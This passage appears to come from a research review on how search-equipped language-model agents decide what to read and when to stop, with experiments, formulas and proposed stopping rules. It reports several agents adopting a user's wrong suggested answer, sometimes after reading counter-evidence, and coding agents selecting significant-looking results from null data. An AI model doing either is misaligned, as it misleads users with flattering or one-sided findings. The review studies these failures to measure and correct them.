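The same study offers some evidence that expectations affect what agents look for. The researchers traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. In more than half of the queries, it came from the model's own reasoning rather than a retrieved document, and this share rose above 60% later in the search. When agents retrieved a document that supported the right answer, they used it within the next three rounds only 25–32% of the time, depending on the model.

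This shows that agents direct their searches mainly with their own ideas, but the searches need not be one-sided, because a query designed to refute the agent's guess would also count as coming from its own reasoning. The danger arises when the queries can return only evidence that supports the guess. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove that even a perfect Bayesian can become more confident without getting closer to the truth if someone chooses the evidence to fit the Bayesian's hypothesis without the Bayesian knowing.

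Sometimes an agent makes up a claim that steers the rest of its search. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) checked the logs of deep-research agents for steps that relied on an earlier unsupported claim. On 100 tasks they had chosen for provoking errors, such steps made up only 0.2–1.8% of the planned steps in the five agents for which they report this figure. However, a single false claim near the start could affect everything after it.

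### An answer the user suggests

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested what happens when the user names a wrong answer. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. In one collection, the question was who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". Three first-hand records from the time supported the correct author, Dagny Vantiel. Three later documents credited Maren Corvane, and the rest were irrelevant. Most documents were about a sentence long.

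Each agent could make up to eight tool calls, counting each search and each opened document. A search returned the titles and text snippets of up to three documents. In one condition, the agent received only the question. In another, the user added: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" The suggested answer was the wrong seed. Xiao and Yu ran both conditions on the same 200 collections, so the user's sentence was the only planned difference for each model.

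Counter-evidence here means the documents that support the correct author. The table shows how often each agent surfaced and opened at least one of them, first without a seed and then with the wrong seed. The last column covers only the runs in which the agent opened counter-evidence.

| Model | Accuracy lost with wrong seed, in points | Surfaced counter-evidence | Opened counter-evidence | Gave the wrong answer after opening it |
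|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% |
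| Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | None detected | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% | 1% → 1% |
| Opus 5 | None detected | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0% → 0% |

The user's single, hesitant sentence lowered the two GPT models' scores by more than 40 points. It had no detectable effect on three of the Claude models, and for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5 the data were precise enough to rule out a change of more than 5 points. The affected models mostly gave wrong answers instead of declining to choose. Xiao and Yu excluded a tenth model, Fable 5, because it often returned empty responses, and more often in one condition than the other.

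The GPT models went wrong at the first stage. The share of Luna's searches that returned more documents for the wrong author than for the right one rose from about 40% without a seed to 84% with the wrong seed. The wrong seed also raised the share of Luna's queries containing the suggested name from 14% to 79%. Sol never gave the user's answer in the 66 runs where it opened a document for the correct author, so its problem was finding the evidence rather than weighing it.

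Qwen3-Next usually had the evidence on its results page but didn't read it. Among runs where counter-evidence appeared, it opened at least some of that evidence in 77% of those without a seed, but in only 39% of those with the wrong seed.

Most of the points that MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 lost with a wrong seed came from runs in which they had already opened evidence for the right answer. GLM-5 opened counter-evidence in 73.7% of its runs with the wrong seed, and gave the user's answer in a quarter of those. Runs that did both made up about 18% of the total, compared with less than 1% without a seed, so they account for some 18 of the 21 points it lost. By the same calculation, such runs account for about 13 of MiniMax's 21.5 points and 10 of Haiku's 15.

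These models need different remedies. Sol would probably do better if it searched more widely, but GLM-5 had usually found the relevant evidence already. Xiao and Yu also tried instructions to look for opposing evidence. With one of these instructions, MiniMax opened more opposing evidence but became less accurate.

### Preference, trust or a copied name

The experiment doesn't show that Luna and Sol were trying to prove the user right. The user had asked them to check a name, and an obvious way to do that is to search for it. The search engine in the experiment ranks documents by matching words, so a query that contains "Maren Corvane" tends to return the documents that credit Maren Corvane. An agent could therefore get skewed results even while sincerely trying to test the claim. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they can't separate this copying of words from a search driven by preference.

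A search engine that matched meanings instead of words might return documents about the tables regardless of whom they credited, and the GPT models might then lose much less accuracy. The collections were also tiny, whereas on the open web a search for the wrong author could turn up a page that corrects the mistake. But most users ask about subjects on which more than three pages repeat the popular view.

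The agents may also have given the user some credit for knowing the subject. Kawada and Kellis's formula shows that a user who is right more often than not provides evidence just by stating a belief. The agents had three documents supporting each author, so an agent that didn't notice that the first-hand records were more reliable would see a tie, and there is some sense in letting the user's opinion break a tie. Xiao and Yu say their results are compatible with confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy.

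The other conditions provide a little more evidence. When the user suggested the correct author, accuracy rose by between 2.0 and 30.5 points, with Luna gaining the most. Luna lost 43.5 points when the user suggested a wrong author, so its accuracy differed by about 74 points depending on which author the user named. Ordinary trust could not easily justify that much influence from a user who says they aren't sure. But copying the name into the query would produce much the same result, because it would help when the name was right and hurt when it was wrong.

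In another condition, the agents had to state their own hypothesis before searching. This changed accuracy by less than 10 points for every model, and the change was detectable only for GLM-5. These results don't establish that users' suggestions influence agents much more than their own expectations do, because the agents had no knowledge of these fictional worlds and so had little basis for a hypothesis. A model that remembers a specific answer from its training might be much less likely to change its answer.

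### Whether the suggestion also shortened the search

Sol's missing counter-evidence could have come from two different kinds of search. The agent might search for the suggested author, open a document that credits him, and answer after two calls. Or it might run five searches that all contain the suggested name, open three documents, and use all eight calls it is allowed. Only the first search stops early; the problem with the second is that its queries are one-sided. Xiao and Yu would record both as failing to surface counter-evidence, and neither their main results nor their appendices give the number of calls used with and without a seed.

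*LiveBrowseComp* compares old questions with new ones, so it doesn't fill this gap. Neither it nor the benchmarks of premature stopping compare welcome findings with unwelcome ones. There is therefore only indirect evidence that research agents stop sooner when they find the answer they favour. People stop sooner in this situation, agents finish faster on questions they may already know the answer to, and a user's suggestion can change what some agents read.

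One of Xiao and Yu's results hints that agents stop early whichever answer they have found. Without a seed, five of the nine models surfaced counter-evidence in exactly 151 of the 200 collections. This agreement suggests that the results of the first obvious query usually determined whether an agent found counter-evidence, and that agents seldom tried a query different enough to find more. Counter-evidence could be found in at least some of the other 49 collections, because Sonnet 5 surfaced it in 161 when it had the wrong seed.

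Xiao and Yu came closer to observing an early stop in their experiment on the order of search results. The agent had only three calls. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the wrong answer, one supporting the right answer and one that was irrelevant, and they swapped the order of the first two. Putting the wrong document first made nine of the ten models more likely to give the wrong answer, by 7.6 to 66 points. The result for Fable 5 was again unreliable. When they instead supplied the full evidence and removed the search tools, the order had a detectable effect on only one model.

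Opus 5 had resisted the user's wrong suggestion, but it was vulnerable when the wrong document came first, opening the document for the right answer in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58 runs, but did so in 43% of the other 142 (37% after correcting the grading errors that Xiao and Yu later identified). It could have read both sides with three calls, one to search and two to open the leading documents. However, the snippets sometimes showed what a document claimed, so Opus 5 may have known about the disagreement without opening the second document.

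An agent that opens the first result and then answers would produce this pattern without favouring either answer beforehand. Knowing how often Opus 5 left the wrong document unopened when the right one came first would help show whether it stopped more readily after one answer than the other, but Xiao and Yu break down the openings only for the runs with the wrong document first.

They also studied agents that had started down an unproductive path, in one version by inserting ten steps of fruitless research into the agent's history. This made eight of the nine models less likely to change direction than an equally long but neutral history did. The share of runs in which Qwen3-Next changed direction fell from 87% to 23.5%, and the shares for the other seven affected models fell by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. The inserted steps skewed the search without necessarily shortening it.

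In another version, the agents did the fruitless work themselves. The experimenters rigged the first five searches to favour a dead end and let the agent search freely from the sixth, within a budget of 12 calls. Opus 5 reached the sixth search in 99.5% of runs, MiniMax M2.5 in 83.0%, Sonnet 4.6 in 21.5% and Qwen3-Next in 12.5%. Some agents may have used up their calls on opening documents, but many runs ended before the agent could find anything better. Xiao and Yu didn't run a matching version in which the first five searches favoured the right path, so we can't tell from these figures whether agents would have searched for longer if the early results had pointed the other way.

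## Measuring the decision to stop apart from the choice of what to read

As the sleep supplement example showed, readers can't tell from a one-sided report whether it resulted from the agent's queries, its choice of documents or an early stop. It could also be luck, since six trials drawn at random from a large, evenly divided literature include at least five favourable ones 11% of the time. Even the full search log isn't enough to tell whether the agent would have kept searching after a different result. Finding out requires an experiment that changes one of the agent's decisions and holds the others fixed.

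### A pool with a known average

Xiao and colleagues use a fixed pool of candidate documents, so they know what the agent could have read as well as what it did read. Each document has a score between −1 and +1. Most of their questions come from MS2, a dataset of medical systematic reviews. For these questions, the score is the probability that a study reports a significant increase in some outcome minus the probability that it reports a significant decrease. A study with a 70% probability of an increase, 20% of no difference and 10% of a decrease scores +0.6. One experiment used 200 questions and 3,169 studies, about 16 per question.

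The benchmark is the average score of all documents in the pool, weighted equally. Xiao and colleagues use the term "Opened Mean" for the average over only the documents the agent read. If the pool averages +0.1 and the Opened Mean is +0.5, the agent's reading was slanted by 0.4. The benchmark describes only the pool, so it is misleading too if the pool's studies are bad.

### Replacing one decision at a time

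The main experiment replaces the agent's choice of documents, its choice of when to stop, or both. The replacement for the first is a random draw in which every document is equally likely. The replacement for the second is a fixed length of ten rounds, with one document per round. Write $\theta_{ab}$ for the expected Opened Mean, where $a$ is 1 if the agent picks the documents and 0 if the draw is random, and $b$ is 1 if the agent decides when to stop and 0 if the search always runs for ten rounds. The effects are

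$$\Delta_{\text{sel}} = \theta_{10} - \theta_{00}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{stop}} = \theta_{01} - \theta_{00},$$

$$\Delta_{\text{int}} = \theta_{11} - \theta_{10} - \theta_{01} + \theta_{00}.$$

The interaction, $\Delta_{\text{int}}$, is whatever the two decisions do together beyond the sum of their separate effects. All three add up to $\theta_{11} - \theta_{00}$, the total difference between the agent's own search and a random search of fixed length. Some invented averages show how this works:

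| | Ten rounds | Agent decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Agent picks documents | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The selection effect is 0.20, the stopping effect is 0.02 and the interaction is 0.08. The stopping effect is measured on searches with random documents, which users never get. When an agent picks its own documents, as it does for real reports, deciding when to stop adds 0.10, the sum of the stopping effect and the interaction.

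Xiao and colleagues ran each of the four combinations three times on 200 questions with each of two open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, for a total of 4,800 searches. When the agents decided how long to search, they stopped after about 5 of the 10 rounds on average.

### What the stopping results leave open

The selection effects were fairly consistent across runs. If an agent's choices raised the Opened Mean on a question in one run, they tended to raise it in the next. Xiao and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between questions rather than chance differences between runs. It was about 0.68 for selection effects and 0.10 for stopping effects, with almost no difference between the models. Their notation usually means that such figures apply to averages over three runs. If so, the figures for a single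 run would be about 0.42 and 0.04.

The stopping effect on a question in one run barely predicts the effect on the same question in the next. One explanation is that stopping had no systematic effect. If an agent stops at a time unrelated to what it has found, and the documents are random, five documents have the same expected average as ten, but the average of five varies more by chance.

But a systematic bias could produce the same result. Suppose stopping raised the Opened Mean by 0.05 on all 200 questions. The intraclass correlation would be zero because the effect would be the same for every question. The average signed stopping effect would distinguish this bias from noise, but Xiao and colleagues don't report it. A correlation of 0.68 shows that selection effects repeat, but not that they are large.

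Even a signed average might miss direction-dependent stopping, because a positive score means that an outcome increased, whether or not the study supported the agent's favoured answer. An agent that expected increases on half the questions and decreases on the other half could push the Opened Mean up by 0.05 on the first half and down by 0.05 on the second, which would average to zero. The effects would then differ between questions, so the low correlation is some evidence against large effects of this kind. It would be better to ask the model for its expected answer before the search and reverse the scores where necessary, so that a positive score always meant support for that answer. The experiment also had no user with a stated preference, and both models are much weaker than current commercial agents.

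It is also unclear how often the models themselves decided to stop. The method needs a known probability for each decision, so a program may make the final choice at random. In a separate experiment on PERSPECTRUM, a dataset of debatable claims with documents for and against each, the program stopped the search with a probability of 75% if the model recommended stopping and 10% if it recommended continuing. Under this rule, an agent that always recommended continuing would average only 6.5 of 10 rounds. An agent that recommended stopping 60% of the time after favourable evidence and 40% of the time after unfavourable evidence would stop 49% and 36% of the time, so a gap of 20 points would shrink to 13. If the medical searches used a similar rule, the random choice would have hidden part of any effect of the evidence on stopping.

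### Correcting a one-sided reading list

Xiao and colleagues also try to estimate the pool's average from a single search. They give more weight to a document that the agent opened but was unlikely to choose, because it stands in for similar documents the agent passed over. Pollsters weight hard-to-reach people in much the same way. In a pool of 20, a random draw gives each document a 5% chance, so a document that had a 20% chance gets a quarter of the normal weight.

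Documents from later rounds also get more weight, because many searches stop before those rounds. If a search had a 50% chance of reaching round 6, a document it opened in that round counts twice, to make up for the searches that stopped earlier.

These weights apply to prediction errors, not to the scores themselves. Before the search, a statistical model predicts the score of every document in the pool from features that are visible without reading it. The estimate starts from the average prediction and adjusts it using the documents that the agent opened:

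$$\hat\theta = \bar m + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Y_t - m_t}{N\,p_t\,s_t}.$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average prediction for the pool, $N$ is the number of documents in it, and $K$ is the maximum number of rounds. For the document opened in round $t$, $Y_t$ is the true score, $m_t$ the predicted score, $p_t$ the probability of choosing it, and $s_t$ the probability of reaching that round. The search ends after round $T$. The estimate equals the pool's average in expectation, even if the predictions are poor, provided that the probabilities are right, every document had some chance of being chosen, and every round had some chance of being reached. The estimate varies a lot in short searches, so the final version, called CESS, keeps only part of the adjustment (about 55% in the main medical test).

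Simulations on 500 invented pools tested each kind of weight. With all the weights, the bias was within about 0.005 of zero, whether the searches had biased selection or evidence-dependent stopping. The bias was 0.080 without the selection weights and −0.009 without the stopping weights.

Stopping mattered about a tenth as much as selection here, but that ratio may not hold for real agents, because the experimenters chose how strongly the simulated agents' stopping depended on the evidence. The ratio also depends on the formula, which adds up the errors and divides by the fixed maximum $K$. For any one pool, leaving out the stopping weights means that too little of the adjustment is applied. If the predictions are 0.10 too low on average and the agent completes half the rounds on average, the estimate will be 0.05 too low, whichever findings ended the searches. The Opened Mean is more sensitive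 to stopping because it divides by the number of documents read, as the average score did in the ten-document search.

The correction's accuracy on real documents was mixed. The table shows the average error against the pool's true average.

| Test | Opened Mean | Predictions alone | CESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS2, four rounds | 0.174 | 0.257 | 0.158 |
| PERSPECTRUM, first two searches of a public agent | 0.573 | 0.240 | 0.229 |
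| PERSPECTRUM, up to ten rounds | 0.411 | 0.420 | 0.310 |

The public agent was Open Deep Research, with its usual search tool replaced by one that searched the fixed pool. CESS reduced this agent's error by 60%, a result Xiao and colleagues emphasize, but nearly all of the improvement came from the predictions, which ignore what the agent read. In the ten-round test, giving every question the same answer (the average from a separate set of questions) produced an error of 0.279, lower than CESS's. CESS also put the conclusion in the wrong category (for, against or neutral) 52% of the time, compared with 42% for the Opened Mean.

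CESS made the conclusion depend less on the order of the search results. On MS2, putting the supporting studies first instead of the opposing ones changed the Opened Mean by 0.245 and the CESS estimate by 0.148. But an auditor can't apply the method to an ordinary search of the open web, where nobody knows the pool or the probability of opening each page. When the agent had no chance of opening some documents in a known pool, Xiao and colleagues give a range instead of a single estimate. If the agent couldn't open a quarter of the pool, that range is 0.5 wide on a scale from −1 to +1.

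### Why a corrected conclusion can't assign blame

Suppose the pool's average is 0.2, an agent that sees the supporting documents first has an Opened Mean of 0.6, and one that sees the opposing documents first has an Opened Mean of −0.2. The order of the results changed the Opened Mean by 0.8. If the correction works perfectly, both estimates become 0.2, and comparing them would wrongly suggest that the order had no effect.

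A perfect correction gives the same answer whether an agent stops after two documents or reads ten, so comparing corrected answers can't show the effect of stopping early. Xiao and colleagues prove that this holds for any method that recovers the pool's average, in expectation, however the agent searches. Consistent with this, the difference between two CESS estimates in their 4,800 searches had a rank correlation with the directly measured selection effect of only 0.27 for OLMo and 0.24 for Qwen. Correcting for what the agent read can show an auditor what the documents support, but to find out whether stopping was at fault, the auditor has to change when the agent stops and run it again.

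### Rerunning an agent on altered data

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) reran coding agents, which write and run their own programs, to study how they analyse experimental data. They simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured at two points. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 led with a significant result in 54% of its usable reports, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

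To find out how far an agent's choice of analysis depended on the results, they keep the program that the agent wrote for its chosen analysis and run it on many random subsamples of the data. On some subsamples the analysis gives a p-value at least as small as the one the agent originally reported, and on others it doesn't. They then start the agent afresh on subsamples of both kinds, with the original instructions, and count how often it chooses the same analysis. If $p$ is the reported p-value, the selection multiplier is

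$$\lambda = \frac{P(\text{agent chooses the analysis} \mid \text{its p-value is at most } p)}{P(\text{agent chooses the analysis})},$$

and the corrected p-value is $\lambda p$. An agent that would have chosen the analysis whatever the result has a multiplier of 1 and keeps its original p-value.

In the simulated trials, Luna chose its original analysis again on 10.1% of the favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the others. Among the analyses it chose again on both kinds of subsample, the median multiplier was 19. Using the corrected p-values reduced the false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. On real data about a minimum-wage increase in New Jersey, Luna's multiplier was 1.72, which raised its p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. Sonnet's multiplier was 1.00, although it had reported significant effects in most of the simulated trials. An agent's behaviour on one task is therefore a poor guide to its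 behaviour on another.

This experiment measures the choice of analysis, not the decision to stop. An agent that stopped at the first significant result and one that ran every possible analysis and reported the best would both have high multipliers. The agents' reports suggest that they behaved more like the second. In reports that led with a significant result, the median number of tests they reported running was 90 for Luna and 312 to 378 for the others. If the tests were independent, an agent that stopped at the first significant one would run only about 20 on average. These counts aren't conclusive, because the tests overlap and an agent can run dozens at once before looking at any results.

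### Comparing decisions at the same step

Stopping also depends on how long the search has been going, and this can look like a response to evidence. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* shows how to separate the two. It broke an agent's search tool and tested whether the agent became more likely to stop as useless results accumulated. The obvious test is to compare long runs of useless results with short ones, but this gave a score of +0.5 to a simulated agent whose stopping depended only on how long it had been searching, because long runs come later in the search.

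They therefore compared stopping rates at the same step. The score was the stopping rate when the agent had judged every result so far useless, minus the rate when it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. They asked for these judgments in a separate copy of the conversation so that asking wouldn't affect the search. Four open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02, so they weren't more likely to stop after an unbroken run of useless results. When an outside program forced the same models to answer after five useless results in a row, the scores rose to between +0.33 and +0.37, which shows that the measure can detect stopping that depends on the results.

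The comparison concerns whether evidence is useful, not which answer it supports, but the same method would work for direction.

### A test with reversed evidence

The test below is hypothetical, and its results are invented. It measures whether an agent is more likely to stop searching when the evidence favours the answer its user hopes for.

The placebo question doesn't suit this test, because a trial that finds no benefit isn't the exact opposite of one that finds a benefit. A better question has two interchangeable answers, such as which of two fictional supplements, A or B, improves sleep more. The user tells the agent they hope the answer is A. The agent has no prior knowledge of either supplement, and the user's hope isn't evidence, so the agent has no good reason to stop searching sooner when the results favour A.

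1. Let the agent search until it has opened three trials, and save the whole history just before its next move.
2. Make a copy and exchange A and B everywhere except in the user's message, including in the agent's own queries and notes. If two trials favoured A and one favoured B, the copy has two for B and one for A.
3. Resume the agent 200 times from each version, and record only whether it stops or searches again.

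The two versions match in length, order and strength of evidence. An agent that stops after a set time, or as soon as the evidence favours either answer, will stop about equally often in both. The choice of what to read can't explain a difference in stopping either, because the documents are the same apart from the exchanged names, and the test ends before the agent opens another.

Suppose the agent stops in 120 of 200 runs when the evidence favours A and in 80 of 200 when it favours B. The rates are 60% and 40%, and the 95% margin of error on the difference is

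$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{200}} \approx 0.096.$$

The gap is 20 points, plus or minus about 10. With 50 runs of each version, the same rates would give a margin of 19 points and barely rule out a gap of zero. The experimenter must also fix the number of runs beforehand. Adding runs until the gap becomes significant would be optional stopping, and Gunsilius and colleagues give the same warning about adding reruns to their own method.

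Four hundred runs from one saved search would show only how the agent behaves in that search. Resuming once from each version of 200 different searches would show more about how the agent behaves in general. If an experimenter resumes several times from each search, the analysis should treat each question as one unit, as Xiao and colleagues do, because runs that share a question aren't independent.

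The names could also cause a gap if the model finds one more plausible. To check this, the experimenter can repeat the test with a user who hopes for B and with one who expresses no hope. If the hope is responsible, the gap should reverse in the first case and disappear in the second.

Editing the history convincingly may be the hardest part. When Gunsilius and colleagues first reran agents on subsamples, the agents noticed that the data no longer matched its description and spent some of their time trying to reconcile the two. A trial that names A in its title and B in its results could distract a research agent in the same way. Some companies also hide most of their models' reasoning, so an outside experimenter can't swap the names in it and would have to remove the reasoning from both versions.

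A difference in stopping rates at a single decision can have a large effect over a whole search. If the rates of 60% and 40% held for three decisions in a row, only 6% of searches would still be running when the evidence favoured A, compared with 22% when it favoured B. In the runs that continue, the agent's next query also shows whether it is searching only for the benefits of A.

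## Fixed evidence budgets and sequential stopping rules

If an agent stops sooner when it finds the answer it favours, its developer can choose the stopping point instead. The simplest way is a fixed evidence budget, which sets in advance how many searches the agent makes or how many documents it opens. A sequential stopping rule, borrowed from statistics, lets the agent stop early, but only once it has enough evidence to keep the error rate low. Such rules work better for agents that analyse data than for agents that read web pages, because the rules require knowing how often misleading evidence turns up.

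### Exact budgets, floors and caps

A cap is the most an agent may read, a floor is the least it must read, and an exact budget sets both to the same number. The limits in current products, such as Google's 60-minute limit, are caps. A cap alone does nothing to prevent one-sided stopping, because the agent can still stop at any point before reaching it.

The ten-document search described earlier shows how much each kind of budget helps. Each document is equally likely to support X or Y, and the agent stops as soon as X leads by two documents if the budget allows it.

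| Budget | Verdict X | Verdict Y | Tie | Documents read, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10 | 54.9% | 32.2% | 12.9% | 6.8 |
| Floor of 6, cap of 10 | 47.6% | 36.2% | 16.2% | 8.5 |
| Floor of 8, cap of 10 | 43.2% | 37.7% | 19.1% | 9.3 |
| Exactly 10 | 37.7% | 37.7% | 24.6% | 10 |

With a floor of six documents, X leads by at least two after the sixth document in 34.4% of searches, and the agent stops there. In another 31.3%, the first six documents are tied, and X gains a lead of two within the next four documents in 37.5% of those searches. In 23.4%, Y leads by two after six documents, and X can gain a lead of two only if all four remaining documents support it, a chance of one in sixteen. In total, the agent stops with X ahead by at least two in 47.6% of searches.

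The floor therefore removes a bit over two-fifths of the excess verdicts for X. It prevents the agent from stopping on the weakest early leads, but the agent can still choose when to stop between the sixth document and the tenth. A floor far below the cap hardly helps. With a cap of 100 documents, a floor of six lowers X's share only from 84.2% to 82.2%.

An exact budget removes the influence of the results on stopping, as long as nobody extends it. Suppose a user who hopes for X accepts that verdict if the agent reaches it after ten documents, but otherwise asks the agent to read ten more. The agent obeys its budget both times, but the user is doing the optional stopping, because the decision to extend the search depends on the result. The final verdict is then X 51.2% of the time, compared with 41.2% if the agent always reads twenty documents.

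The agent must also be free to report a tie. If its instructions require a definite answer and it settles every tie in favour of X, X wins 62.3% of searches of exactly ten documents, more than under one-sided stopping.

### Faults that remain with a fixed budget

An exact budget fixes how many documents the agent reads but doesn't affect which ones. In the earlier calculation, an agent that always read ten documents still answered X in 63.3% of runs when its queries were worded so that 60% of the results supported X.

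Misreading has the same effect. Suppose the queries are neutral, but the agent misreads one in five of the documents against X as supporting it. Then 60% of the documents appear to support X, and X again gets 63.3% of the verdicts. Copied documents remain a problem, because a budget of ten documents that includes copies provides fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence.

An agent can also meet a budget without benefiting from it, for example by settling on an answer after four documents and then opening six irrelevant ones. In the echo experiment by Yang and colleagues, Search-R1 was required to run extra searches but still switched to the false answer on more than half of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

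### Easy questions and hard questions

A fixed number of documents will be too many for some questions and too few for others. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro tools for searching and opening pages, and capped each at 10, 30 or 100 calls per question. Raising the cap from 10 to 100 increased the average number of searches only from 7.9 to 14.2, while accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 10.3% to 12.6%. Requiring exactly 100 searches would have added about 86 per question.

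Not all of those searches would have been wasted, because an agent that is wrong 87% of the time has hardly finished its research. When the experimenters displayed the remaining budget after every call, accuracy with a cap of 100 rose to 14.6%. With a cap of only 10, the display raised it from 10.3% to 12.8%. (Newer models do far better on this benchmark, as the *LiveBrowseComp* scores show.)

The experimenters also tried something close to a floor. Whenever the agent proposed an answer, the software told it that it still had budget left and should look at different sources before concluding. This continued until the agent had declined to use its tools five times in a row, so the floor was weak: an agent could still refuse to search. Accuracy improved and then levelled off. The software sent the same message whatever the proposed answer was, so it gave no advantage to a favoured one.

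On hard questions, an agent may answer only because its budget has run out. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that can end a search either by answering, when the evidence is sufficient, or by reporting that it can't answer reliably within the permitted number of rounds. An exact budget needs the option to report this as much as any other stopping rule does. Without it, the agent has to present its answer in the same way whether the evidence favours that answer slightly or overwhelmingly.

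### Rules in the prompt and rules in the software

A developer who has chosen a rule can write it into the agent's instructions or have the surrounding software enforce it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* compares the two approaches on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each agent could search a collection of ten paragraphs and take up to eight actions, including its answer. The experimenters controlled when the search tool failed, and a failed search returned a paragraph from another question's collection, which was almost always useless.

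The rule was to answer after five useless results in a row. In the stated version, the rule was in the instructions and the agent had to apply it. In the enforced version, the software asked the agent whether each result was useful, counted the replies, and withdrew the search tools after the fifth consecutive "useless". The table shows the average share of correct answers across six patterns of tool failure, including one in which the tool never failed and one in which it never worked. The last column covers agents that had no rule about useless results but knew how many actions they had left and that failing to answer counted as a wrong answer.

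| Model | No rule | Rule stated | Rule enforced | Budget stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 23.7% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 26.7% | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 43.9% | 47.4% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 52.6% | 57.2% | 58.1% |

Stating the rule made little difference, while enforcing it helped every model. The agents recognized 97–100% of the failed results as useless, so poor judgment doesn't explain why they kept searching. Losing count alone doesn't explain it either, because the smaller models still didn't stop when the experimenters displayed a running total of useless results.

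Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, gained 4.3 points from the stated rule and a further 5 from enforcement. On its own, it almost never stopped using a broken tool. On 284 questions it judged five results in a row useless, and it went on to answer only one of those questions. When the software made it answer at that point, it was right on 114 and wrong on 170. Forcing an answer is therefore worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about two-thirds of the credit for a right one. This benchmark did not penalize wrong answers.

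Stating the budget worked about as well as enforcing the rule, but for a different reason. The smaller models mostly waited until their last permitted action to answer. When the experimenters doubled the budget to 16 actions, those models waited until the sixteenth, roughly doubling their calls to a broken tool without getting more answers right. Under the enforced rule, the stopping point didn't change. Waiting for the deadline has some merit for avoiding bias, because it makes a cap work much like an exact budget. But developers can't rely on models to wait, since Qwen3-32B answered at around the sixth of its eight actions.

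A fixed threshold can also stop an agent too early. When the tool recovered just after the fifth failure, the enforced rule lowered Qwen3-8B's success by 21 points and Qwen3-32B's by 14. The rule also relies on the agent to judge its own results, so an agent that dismissed unwelcome documents as useless would end its search with only the welcome ones left to support its answer.

That rule makes agents stop, but a remedy for premature stopping has to keep them going. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* does this with a separate program that monitors the agent. The paper argues that such a program can restart an agent that has written its report and stopped, which a prompt can't do.

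The agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, had to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. It still finished after one shallow pass when a paragraph added to the prompt encouraged it to borrow mechanisms from other fields. The outside program kept it working in two recorded runs. In the run mentioned earlier, the best candidate was no better than the baseline. In the other, the program made the agent try more combinations of mechanisms, and the agent still kept the baseline.

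The program could also reject the agent's choice. Two candidates had almost identical overall scores, 0.6774 and 0.6767, but the first lowered the score for boreal forests by 0.086 and the second by only 0.004. The program accepted the second.

Two runs can't show how often such a program improves the result, and the paper doesn't claim that they do. Sending the agent back because its candidate isn't clearly better than the baseline is also a form of optional stopping, since every extra attempt is another chance for a candidate to look good by luck. Checking each region separately makes a lucky success less likely, but the paper describes no adjustment for the number of attempts. The judge in the program was also GPT-5.5, so it may miss some of the same errors as the agent.

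### Stopping when the evidence covers the question

A developer can base the stopping rule on what the agent has to find out rather than on a count of documents. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the software company Salesforce that prepares sales staff for customer meetings. Before searching, the system outlines the questions its report must answer, so that easily available facts don't determine the plan. It then assigns parts of the outline to separate agents. Each agent first lists what it must find. An agent describing a customer's organization, for example, might list the relevant teams, key roles and decision-makers. The agent then searches until it judges that it has found everything on its list.

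The researchers tested the system on ten customers and graded the reports against a checklist of 124 questions, scoring each answer from 1 to 5. Without the lists, the agents stopped earlier. Their calls to public search tools fell from 327 to 224, and calls to internal ones fell from 90 to 64. The average score fell from 4.31 to 4.02, and the share of questions that scored at least 4 fell from 82% to 74%. The lists added only four minutes to a 43-minute task. This is good evidence that explicit criteria make agents search for longer and cover more of the question. But the scores measured how specific and useful the answers were to sales staff, so we can't tell from them whether the answers were more accurate or less biased.

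Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, also take the judgment away from the agent. Their system starts with a list of the facts needed to answer a question. After each search, a separate small model compares every new sentence with every fact on the list and labels it a match, a partial match or neither. The search ends when every fact has a match. Requiring only one match would end far too many searches after the first round, when 77% of searches on the HotpotQA dataset already had one.

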